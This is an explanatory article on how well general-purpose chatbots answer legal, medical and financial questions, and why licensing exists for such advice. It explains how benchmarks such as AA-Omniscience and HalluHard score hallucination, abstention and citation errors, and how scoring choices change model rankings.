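# Reliability of general-purpose chatbots on professional questions and regulated advice

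## Chatbots, professional questions and licensed advice

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The best-known examples are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google). People ask them for recipes and homework help, and also ask questions they might otherwise take to a lawyer, a doctor, an accountant or a financial adviser. The law reserves some of these professionals' work, such as representing someone in court, diagnosing an illness or recommending a particular investment, for licensed or authorised people and firms. Such work is regulated advice. The assistants hold no professional licence, and their makers did not design them for any particular profession.

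Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. When the model answers from memory, without looking anything up, it draws on what its numerical settings retain from statutes, textbooks and forum posts in that text. Such an answer misses any change in the law since the training text ended, and it reads just as smoothly when the model has retained little about the subject.

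When a chatbot answers with web search, software around the model sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the results. The model writes its answer from that text, usually with links that let the user check the source. But the page may be wrong or describe another country's law, or the model may misread it. In ChatGPT, some questions trigger a search and others do not, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product. So two people can ask similar questions and only one get an answer based on a search, and a test of a model without search may tell us little about the same model with it.

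### Who asks, and how far they trust the answers

Health probably draws the most users. In July, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). This is the company's count of its own users, and it covers a wide range of questions, from lab results to building a healthier routine. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the figure at one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million. Some of the apparent growth may come from looser wording, since the January figure covered "healthcare" and the July figure anything "health-related".

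Independent surveys better measure what share of the public this is. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for advice on their physical or mental health in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so roughly four in ten had no professional check the answer.

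The best recent figures on law come from a UK survey of 3,287 people, conducted in the winter of 2025–26 by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of these chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey can't show whether using a chatbot made people less likely to consult a solicitor, since people who can't afford a solicitor already have more reason to use a chatbot.

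The figure for financial advice has been reported in stronger terms than the data support. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 26% called tools like ChatGPT a reliable source, but 25% chose "somewhat reliable" and only 1% chose "completely". The question also asked about "information or advice" together, so a person who trusts ChatGPT to explain what a pension is and a person who trusts it to pick one would both have called it reliable.

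Use is lower than trust. Among people who manage any personal finances, 16% use AI for at least one task. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% of those who consulted AI about financial products compared its advice with other sources, and a quarter or fewer simply followed it.

### Why some professions need a licence

Most services don't need a licence. The Hamilton Project's *Occupational Licensing and American Workers* contrasts a tailor with a surgeon. A customer can see whether a hem is straight, and if it isn't, the loss is small and the customer can use another tailor next time. A patient can hardly spot an incompetent surgeon in advance, and may be harmed before having any chance to learn from experience.

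Sometimes a client can't judge a professional's work even after it is done. A person who loses a court case doesn't know whether a better lawyer would have won it, and a taxpayer who missed a relief may never find out it existed. Economists call services like these credence goods, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, a 2026 paper that simulates such markets with AI agents, lists medical, legal and financial services among the main examples. Reputation and repeat custom give tailors enough reason to do good work, but they work poorly when customers can't tell good work from bad and when a single mistake, such as missing an appeal deadline or moving a pension into the wrong fund, may be impossible to reverse.

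Licensing is the usual remedy. Applicants must train and pass exams, and Brookings (2016) describes the rationale for this as protecting consumers' safety and maintaining quality. According to testimony before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, regulators then monitor practitioners and discipline those who fall below the standard, if necessary by revoking their licences. In finance, according to PYMNTS, a licensed adviser also owes the client a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care over the client's interests, and carries professional indemnity insurance, which can pay for the damage when the adviser gets it wrong.

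In professional licensing, only the training and exams have much to do with knowing the right answer. The other requirements exist because licensed people also make mistakes, and they determine who notices those mistakes and who pays for them. This matters for any proposal to judge an assistant by its test scores, because a chatbot with a perfect score would still have no insurance and no regulator to answer to. Licensing law also fits chatbots awkwardly because licences attach to people. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing regimes have no way to specify what a credential vouches for when the substance of the work came from somewhere other than its holder.

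Many users assume that a chatbot's advice carries the protections of licensed advice. Only 40% of the consumers in the FCA survey knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose assistant's investment advice went wrong. Among those who use AI for their finances, 41% picked at least one complaints route that does not exist, compared with 21% of all respondents. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a smaller poll of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or would consider buying them. In that poll, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

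Without an institution to vouch for the adviser, users have to judge the answer themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI, notes that users often lack the expertise to do this, and that fluent legal language makes a bad answer more persuasive. Users may not realize that they lack this expertise. In a later KFF poll, most people who use AI or social media for health information were confident that they could tell true information from false.

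Licensing also keeps some people out of the profession, because getting a licence takes time and money, and clients who can't pay the resulting fees go without help. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, reports in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that around 32% of adults there who have a legal problem get no professional support, and it gives cost as one of the common reasons. In the KFF poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. How good an assistant looks therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with, since one that is clearly worse than a solicitor may still be better than a guess.

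### General information and advice on one's own case

A tenant who asks an assistant how much notice a landlord must give before an eviction, and what form the notice must take, is asking for general information. The answer is the same for every tenant under the same rules, and she could have found it in a library.

The tenant then uploads a photo of the notice and asks whether it is valid and whether she has to leave by the date printed on it. She is now asking for advice on her own case. The answer may depend on the type of tenancy, where the home is, and when and how the landlord delivered the notice. She may not know which of these facts matter, so she may well leave out the one that decides the question. A solicitor would ask for that fact, but an assistant might not.

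A mistake in the second answer could also do more harm. The first might leave her with a wrong idea about housing law, which she may never act on, but the second could lead her to give up a home she had a right to stay in, or to stay and lose in court. Many rules on who may give advice depend on some version of this distinction, though they define it differently.

People often ask chatbots for advice on their own situation as well as for general information. One of the real prompts in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) comes from a tenant whose landlord was claiming the whole deposit, and ends "What do i do?" Of the people in the FCA survey who use AI for personal finance, 72% have it summarise or explain information, and 61% have it suggest what they should do based on what they have told it. In the KFF poll, 27% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms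 or general facts about a condition, and 19% to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. Four in ten of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information.

Chatbot products encourage users to bring them professional questions. OpenAI now lets American users connect their medical records so that ChatGPT can compare a new test result with earlier ones. The same announcement warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace the judgment of qualified professionals. There is a decent case for the feature, since an assistant with access to the records has less to guess, and OpenAI maintains that answers are more reliable when they draw on the patient's own documents. But the feature also makes using ChatGPT less like looking up general information and more like consulting a doctor. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data and information officer, made the general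 point about finance in October 2026, saying that AI widens access but can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". She asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

### What a test can record

To find out how often an assistant is wrong, researchers usually start with a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with reference answers or marking criteria. The tenant's first question fits easily into one, but her second fits only if somebody writes out the whole case beforehand. That person has to pick out the facts that matter, which was the hard part for the tenant.

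The best-known form of wrong answer is the hallucination, a statement that the assistant presents as fact but that is false or that no source supports. An invented court case is the standard example. Some tests count true but unsupported statements as hallucinations and others don't, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

The model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that it does not know. If the assistant tells the tenant that it cannot judge the notice from her photograph and that she should take it to a housing adviser, she learns little but is much better off than with a confident wrong date. A test that treats the two replies alike misses a difference that matters to her. Only 27% of the AI users in the FCA survey trust these tools to admit when they don't know something.

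When the Legal Services Board surveyed 1,000 adults about AI in legal services, a minimum guarantee of accuracy was among five protections they were unwilling to trade away. This is reasonable, but nobody can write such a guarantee yet without first establishing how often chatbots err in law, medicine, tax and finance, how a measured error rate could inform a rule about who, or what, may give advice, and what kind of evaluation that rule would need before anyone could rely on it.

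## How a set of questions becomes an error rate

AA-Omniscience is a question set that measures how many facts a language model can recall, and how often it gives a wrong answer when it can't recall the right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. All the questions go through the same procedure, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes in enough detail to follow a question from its source document to the final score.

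### Writing the questions

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from facts in official documentation and well-regarded reference sources, using the latest versions where possible. The agent then revised or discarded the poor questions, and people were responsible for reviewing and validating the output.

Each question must have exactly one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, the rule that limits which losses a party in breach must pay for. Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to the one that the Privy Council, a court of appeal in London, decided in 2020. It also removed questions that only test whether the model has seen a particular document, such as when somebody last edited a manual. Law is an exception because knowing what a specific section of a statute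 provides is part of knowing the law.

The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answers. To keep them hard, Jackson and colleagues tried each one on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to choose the final set. This step probably affects the error rate more than anything else in the design. If a model answers 95 of every 100 ordinary tenancy questions correctly, it would still fail most of a set made up largely of questions like the other five.

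AA-Omniscience gives an error rate for hard questions, not the rate at which a chatbot misleads its users. It works much better for comparing models. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that their groupings of models into more and less reliable may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

### Asking and grading

The model answers from memory, with no documents, search engine or other tools. Its instructions name the topic and ask for the answer without an explanation. They also tell the model to say so if it does not know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer.

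People who ask a chatbot about an eviction notice rarely add an instruction like that, so the test may well produce more abstentions than everyday use does. The instruction also doesn't specify how sure the model must be before answering, so a model that answers when it has a 40% chance of being right hasn't clearly violated it.

A second model then compares each answer with the reference answer and picks one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is less precise than the question asked for, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted. At launch the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues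 chose because its grades matched human grading better than those of three other models they tried, including GPT-5.

Some of the grader's rules matter more for advice than for trivia. In one of its worked examples, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, and replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted. By the same logic, a hedged guess that names only the wrong person would presumably also be marked as not attempted rather than wrong. That is reasonable in a test of whether models admit ignorance, but a tenant who reads "I'm not certain, but you probably have 14 days" may well act on the 14 days.

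The instructions also contradict themselves in places. They require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but give an example in which 1.75 is a correct answer for a height of 1.73 metres. A few odd verdicts among thousands hardly affect a ranking, though they would matter more if a model needed a fixed score to pass.

### Three scores from four counts

Once the grader has finished, four numbers describe everything the test has recorded about a model:

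- c is the number of correct answers
- p is the number of partially correct answers
- i is the number of incorrect answers
- a is the number of abstentions, which the grader marks as not attempted

Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from them:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions and expressed on a scale from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

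The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get fully right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. "Hallucination" here means an incorrect short answer, and nobody checks whether the model invented a source.

The figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are enough to calculate all four counts. On the original questions, the model attempted 93.4%, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 32.8 correctly, and 72.6% of those, or 23.8, were wrong answers. It abstained on 6.6, and the remaining 2.4 or so must be partially correct. Its index is 67.2 − 23.8, or about 43.

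Fable 5.1's "hallucination rate" of 72.6% means that when the model doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one anyway. It answered slightly less than a quarter of all the questions wrongly, but a reader could easily take the rate to mean that nearly three in four of its answers are wrong.

The hallucination rate can even rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Of the 50 questions it didn't get right, it answered 20 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 40%. Now suppose more training lets it correctly answer 20 of the questions it used to abstain on. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but there are now only 30 questions it didn't get right, so the rate rises to 67% even though no user is worse off.

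Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, at 26%. With an accuracy of 16%, that works out to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 had a much higher hallucination rate, but on the same question set it gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions and 67 right ones.

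### Two models with the same index

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with a revised set, v1.1. Two models in the November figures for v1.1 show how much a single score can leave out. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3%, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* rounds to 4%. The rest of the table is calculated from those four numbers.

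| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| Not fully correct | 31.6 | 51.7 |
| Hallucination rate | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong (rate × not fully correct) | 22.1 | 2.2 |
| Partially correct or abstained | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Index (correct − wrong) | 46.3 | 46.1 |

The two models have nearly the same index, even though Fable 5.1 gives ten times as many wrong answers. It also gives 20 more right answers, which offset the additional wrong ones because each wrong answer cancels one right answer in the index.

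Which model is better depends on what the user would do without an answer. Argon leaves about half of these questions without a full answer, which is fine for somebody who can then ring a solicitor but less good for somebody who can't. Fable 5.1 answers most of them, but a person who can't check its answers would have to accept the wrong ones along with the rest.

That person would probably want to know how often an answer is wrong once the model has committed to it, which none of the three scores gives directly. Leaving out partial answers, this rate is i / (c + i). It is 24% for Fable 5.1 (roughly one answer in four) and 4% for Argon (roughly one in 23). Some earlier question sets reported a version of this figure. Jackson and colleagues preferred the index because it explicitly rewards abstention, which is a fair reason, but the older figure is closer to what a user experiences.

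How the scores are combined can also change the ranking. Artificial Analysis also publishes a broader ranking, the Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience enters the index as two components: accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. On the figures above, Fable 5.1 would earn about 8.3 points from these components and Argon about 9.6. This puts Argon clearly ahead, although the same answers produced a tie in the Net Score. Neither formula is a mistake, but they penalize wrong answers differently, and whoever sets the rules for legal or medical advice has to decide how large the penalty should be.

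Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, now leads v1.1 with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, a little over half as many as Fable 5.1 gave. Allowing for rounding, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate must be between 51% and 63%. When it does answer, it is wrong about one time in eight.

A year earlier, the best index was 4.8 and the best accuracy was 39%, on a set that still contained many questions that later became too easy. Results have improved greatly since then. One wrong answer in eight is still a lot if the reader cannot tell which one it is, though these questions were chosen because models found them hard.

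Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates on v1.1, at about 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Going by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), a very small number by current standards. Its low rate suggests that a model doesn't need to store much knowledge to be good at declining questions it would get wrong.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

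Most tests of language models report only accuracy, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of correctly guessing the year of a judgment. It scores a tenth of a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model optimized for accuracy alone should never abstain.

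Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination persists partly because tests reward guessing. Developers tune their models after the initial training and compare them on public tests. If those tests favour a model that always guesses, the tuning will too, and users get a chatbot that answers confidently when it should admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), makes the same criticism of every major evaluation dataset.

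Under the index, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is above zero only when q is more than one half. A model that can judge its own chances should therefore answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and otherwise abstain.

A different penalty would move that threshold. If the penalty for a wrong answer were k points, answering would raise the expected score only when q exceeded k / (1 + k). Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might use a penalty of half a point. The threshold would then fall to one in three, and a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of zero. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold would be 90%. The test's instructions don't mention a penalty, so models must set their level of caution without that information.

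In the launch results, the top model depended on which score was used. Grok 4, from xAI, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the best accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, or about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index, with slightly lower accuracy (36%) but a much lower hallucination rate (48%). Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

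The arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in real chatbots the incentive explains. Every laboratory faced more or less the same public tests in 2025, yet their models' hallucination rates ranged from 26% to above 80%, so developers evidently had considerable freedom to train for caution. Guessing also isn't the only source of error, because a model that has learned something false with great confidence will state it under any scoring rule.

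Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with publicly available weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A high score on general tests of ability didn't guarantee a good index either. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better index than several newer models that rank above it on general tasks, because it abstained more readily.

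Scoring that rewards abstention can favor a model that answers nothing. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. A rule that set only a maximum hallucination rate could therefore be easily met by a useless product. Among the real models, the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

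### Results by field

At launch, no model led in all six domains, and the leaders came from three laboratories. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models were also uneven across domains. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

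Jackson and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs specialised knowledge should look at results for that field. This seems right, and it is a reason not to certify models as reliable in general. A model could be certified because it did well on software questions, then be used for advice on medication, where it may be less reliable.

The published results for each field are too coarse for this purpose. Artificial Analysis shows them as a colour chart, scaled separately for each domain, in which green marks the best model and red the worst. Readers can see which models do well in law compared with other models, but not how many legal questions the best one gets wrong, or whether models make more mistakes in law than in health. The page for v1.1 has the same kind of chart and gives no domain scores in figures.

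Outsiders also cannot reliably work out the numbers from the published questions. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original 6,000, and Jackson and colleagues caution that so few questions do not give reliable results for a single domain.

The domains also don't match the licensed professions. Taxation, for instance, is one of 89 sub-topics, and a model's results on it are combined into a broader score. The company does now publish indexes for single fields, including law, healthcare and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives business knowledge, as measured by AA-Omniscience, a weight of 25% in the Finance & Accounting Index. Work such as building spreadsheets and running analyses counts for 30%. Such an index could help an accountancy firm choose software, but it would be much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot about a pension transfer.

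### When the score moves and the model stays the same

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 public questions and the saturated ones, which had become too easy for models to show differences between them. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models scored lower on the new version, although none had become worse. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

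A small example shows why removing easy questions has this effect. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its index is 40. If 20 of the questions it answered correctly are removed, it has 40 right out of 80, so its accuracy drops to 50% and its index to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because the calculation excludes correct answers. Correcting faulty questions can raise scores, since a model may have lost points on the old set for a correct answer. Fable 5.1's index rose from about 43 to about 46, against the general trend.

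The grader has also changed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash after Google withdrew the older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview in August 2026. Announcing the August change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of that index at the time, so both of its components could have shifted by eight points without moving the total by a full point.

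Two of the company's announcements offer some evidence of a real effect. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 an index of 40. The September figures for the same model, an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, give an index of 43. The new grader is the most likely cause, though other changes in the test setup may have contributed. The three-point difference is not trivial, since Fable 5 led the next best model by seven points in June.

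Chance is a much less likely explanation. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found a standard deviation below 0.005. They must have measured this on a scale from −1 to 1, because a single changed answer would move the 100-point index by more than 0.005. On the 100-point scale, the standard deviation is less than half a point.

A model can also be run in more than one way under the same name. Fable 5.2 scores 67 at its maximum effort setting, which allows the most computation per answer, and 64 two settings lower. Some answers may come from another model, because Anthropic can pass a question sent to a Fable model to a different Claude model when a safety filter flags it. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on the full Intelligence Index, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific questions. Testing the whole setup makes sense because customers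 may get the same one. But the score then applies to a particular setup on a particular date, and the developer can change the setup without changing the name.

Training a model on the test questions can also raise its score without making it more reliable in general. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions secret, or "held out". When it launched v1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points and the correlation was 0.991 (the maximum is 1), so the public questions are a good stand-in for the whole set. The comparison provides little evidence yet about the effect of training on the public questions, because they were new and developers had hardly had time to use them.

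### What the questions leave out

All the original questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries, so a good score in law is weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles, say, Polish tenancy law. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information that first became public in 2025, so they hardly test whether a chatbot's answers reflect recent changes in the law.

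GPT-5 wrote the questions, which is another possible source of bias. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its phrasing might suit other models in the GPT-5 family, and they suggest using several models to write future questions. GPT-5 itself, at its high setting, had an index of about −10 at launch, so any such advantage wasn't enough to lift it above zero, though a smaller advantage is still possible.

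The ban on tools makes the test cleaner, but the score includes errors that a web search might have prevented. Artificial Analysis is probably right that knowledge still matters when a chatbot can search, because the model needs it to choose the right search terms. The launch announcement gives the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol. A model unfamiliar with the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

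The short answers are the most serious limit for anyone interested in advice. One example question in the grader's instructions is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 case. A program can instantly check the answer, Faulkner County, but a lawyer would look up that kind of fact and a client would never ask for it. Real advice runs to several paragraphs and may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, so tests of longer answers, such as HalluHard, have to check each claim. AA-Omniscience also counts every wrong answer equally, whether it gives the wrong county or the wrong deadline for an appeal.

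The test also gives no credit for asking for missing information. Its designers made sure that each question contains all the context needed to answer it. If a model replies that it needs more information, the grader records an abstention, which scores zero. But asking for the missing fact could be the most useful reply to the tenant with the eviction notice.

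## Why error rates differ between fields

AA-Omniscience doesn't publish error rates by field, but HalluHard, a question set released in February 2026, does. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and computer programming, and it tests long answers instead of single facts. The differences between fields look large. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered without web search, 85.6% of its claims about medical guidelines failed the check, compared with 44.8% of its claims about legal cases.

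The questions that researchers write about law and medicine differ as much as the fields do, so there could be several reasons why chatbots appear about twice as reliable on law as on medicine.

### How HalluHard checks a long answer

In each HalluHard test, the model answers an opening question and two follow-ups. A second model plays the user and generates each follow-up from the conversation so far. The instructions require the model being tested to cite a source wherever it relies on one. Some of the legal questions come from an earlier Stanford study.

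To limit costs, HalluHard uses 100 opening questions each in law, research and medicine. A program picks out the claims in each answer that come with a citation and samples five of them, which gives up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. An automated judge with web access first checks that the cited source exists and matches the details given. It then opens the source, even if it is a PDF, and looks for text that supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

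The judge is strict, failing sources that only partly support a claim and citations with small errors. It rejected one real article because the model had given its last page as 644 instead of 645, though a human checker accepted the citation. A person who reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims agreed with 94% of its verdicts on whether the source was real and 86% of those on whether it supported the claim.

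HalluHard counts a correct treatment as a hallucination if the model cites a guideline that doesn't mention it, and it never samples false statements that have no citation. So the 85.6% is not the share of medical statements that were false.

For coding, unlike the other fields, the judge reads the whole answer, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in it. The judge looks for packages that don't exist, wrong installation instructions, and functions that don't exist or don't work as described. A single such error fails the answer. The test uses all 200 coding conversations, which gives 600 answers per model.

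| Field | What the rate counts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | Claims | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | Claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | Claims | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | Whole answers | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The coding rates therefore count whole answers with errors, while the rates for the other three fields count individual claims. If an answer contains five claims and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 41% chance of containing at least one error. Counting whole answers gives a higher error rate, so the coding rates would probably be even lower if HalluHard counted individual claims. With search, all four of Opus 4.5's rates lie between 29% and 33%, but they are this close partly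 because the coding rate counts whole answers, so they don't show that search made the fields equally reliable.

The three-answer format also affects the fields differently. In law, research and medicine, failures become more common as the conversation goes on. One reason seems to be that a model's input includes its own earlier answers, and it builds on the mistakes in them. Among seven models checked on research questions, 4% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later ones, depending on the model. In coding, failures become less common because the follow-ups tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function. A test with only one answer per conversation would therefore have shown a smaller gap between coding and the other fields.

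### What web search changes

Only Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking were tested both with and without search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's Gemini returned and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The two models behaved differently enough to be informative, though the sample is small.

Search cut Opus 4.5's failure rate by about two thirds in research and medicine, but by only a quarter in law. Its failure rate in law, which was much lower than in medicine without search, was slightly higher with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search cut the rate by about a third in research and medicine and by half in coding, but barely changed it in law. The two increases in the table, for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Opus 4.5 in coding, are small enough to be due to chance.

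HalluHard reports the two checks separately for research questions, and search greatly reduced the share of claims with invented sources. The share of Opus 4.5's claims citing a source that the judge couldn't match to a real one fell from 38.6% without search to 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, it fell from 28.1% to 6.4%.

Web search is much less effective against real sources that don't support the claim than against invented ones. A claim with an invented source also fails the check for whether the source supports it, so subtracting the rate of invented sources from that check's failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source wrongly. For GPT-5.2-thinking, this share was about 46% without search and 45% with it. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 45% to about 23% with search. A user who finds that a linked page exists has therefore learned rather little about whether the claim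 is right.

Opus 4.5's advantage may come partly from its choice of sources. With search, Claude cited encyclopedia-type pages much more often than GPT did, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT was often citing documents it hadn't read in full. HalluHard gives this as the likely explanation for the difference. If so, the test partly rewards a model for citing pages it can easily open, though a lawyer or doctor might well prefer the research papers.

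It is less clear why search helped so little in law. One plausible explanation, though only a guess, is that the models could already identify real cases without search and mostly made errors about what the court had decided, which a page of search results often doesn't settle. Legal error rates also varied a lot with reasoning effort. Without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of legal claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium (the setting used in the table) and 25.7% at high. Going from medium to high effort helped more than adding search did.

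All these models have since been replaced, and OpenAI reports much lower hallucination rates for its newer ones on its own measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave its rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same afternoon. OpenAI also changed the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It described the changes as fixes that made the numbers its best estimate of the models' performance. Newer models are very likely better than those in the table, but users can't tell from a single company figure whether they have improved as much in law as in coding.

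### How much text is public

The most obvious reason error rates differ between fields is that some fields have more training text than others. A model should be more accurate on a fact that appears in thousands of training documents than on one that appears in two.

The largest test of this idea is *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). Naser asked ten models, without search, to list academic papers on about a hundred topics in four fields, citing only papers they were confident existed, and then looked up 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. The databases could not confirm 26.6% of the references in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

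This order fits the explanation well. AI researchers post most of their papers online for free, and other people discuss them in blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with few readers. The confirmed references also support the explanation, since 77% to 92% of them, depending on the model, were to papers that are free to read, compared with about half of all published papers. The papers were also unusually highly cited, with a median of at least 359 citations for every model, but this is weaker evidence because half the prompts asked for important and influential papers.

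The percentages need careful interpretation because this audit often classed slightly garbled references as hallucinated. It gave each reference a matching score from 0 to 100, based on its title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Naser found that 58.3% of these failures scored between 65 and 79. In a separate check of 75 references from that band, 71 were real papers. Only 6.0% of the failures bore no resemblance to any paper in the databases.

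If the references in that band count as real, the overall rate falls from about 42% to 17%. The audit gives these looser rates for each model but not for each field, so we can't tell whether structural engineering would still come last. It might not if the titles of engineering papers are easier to get slightly wrong.

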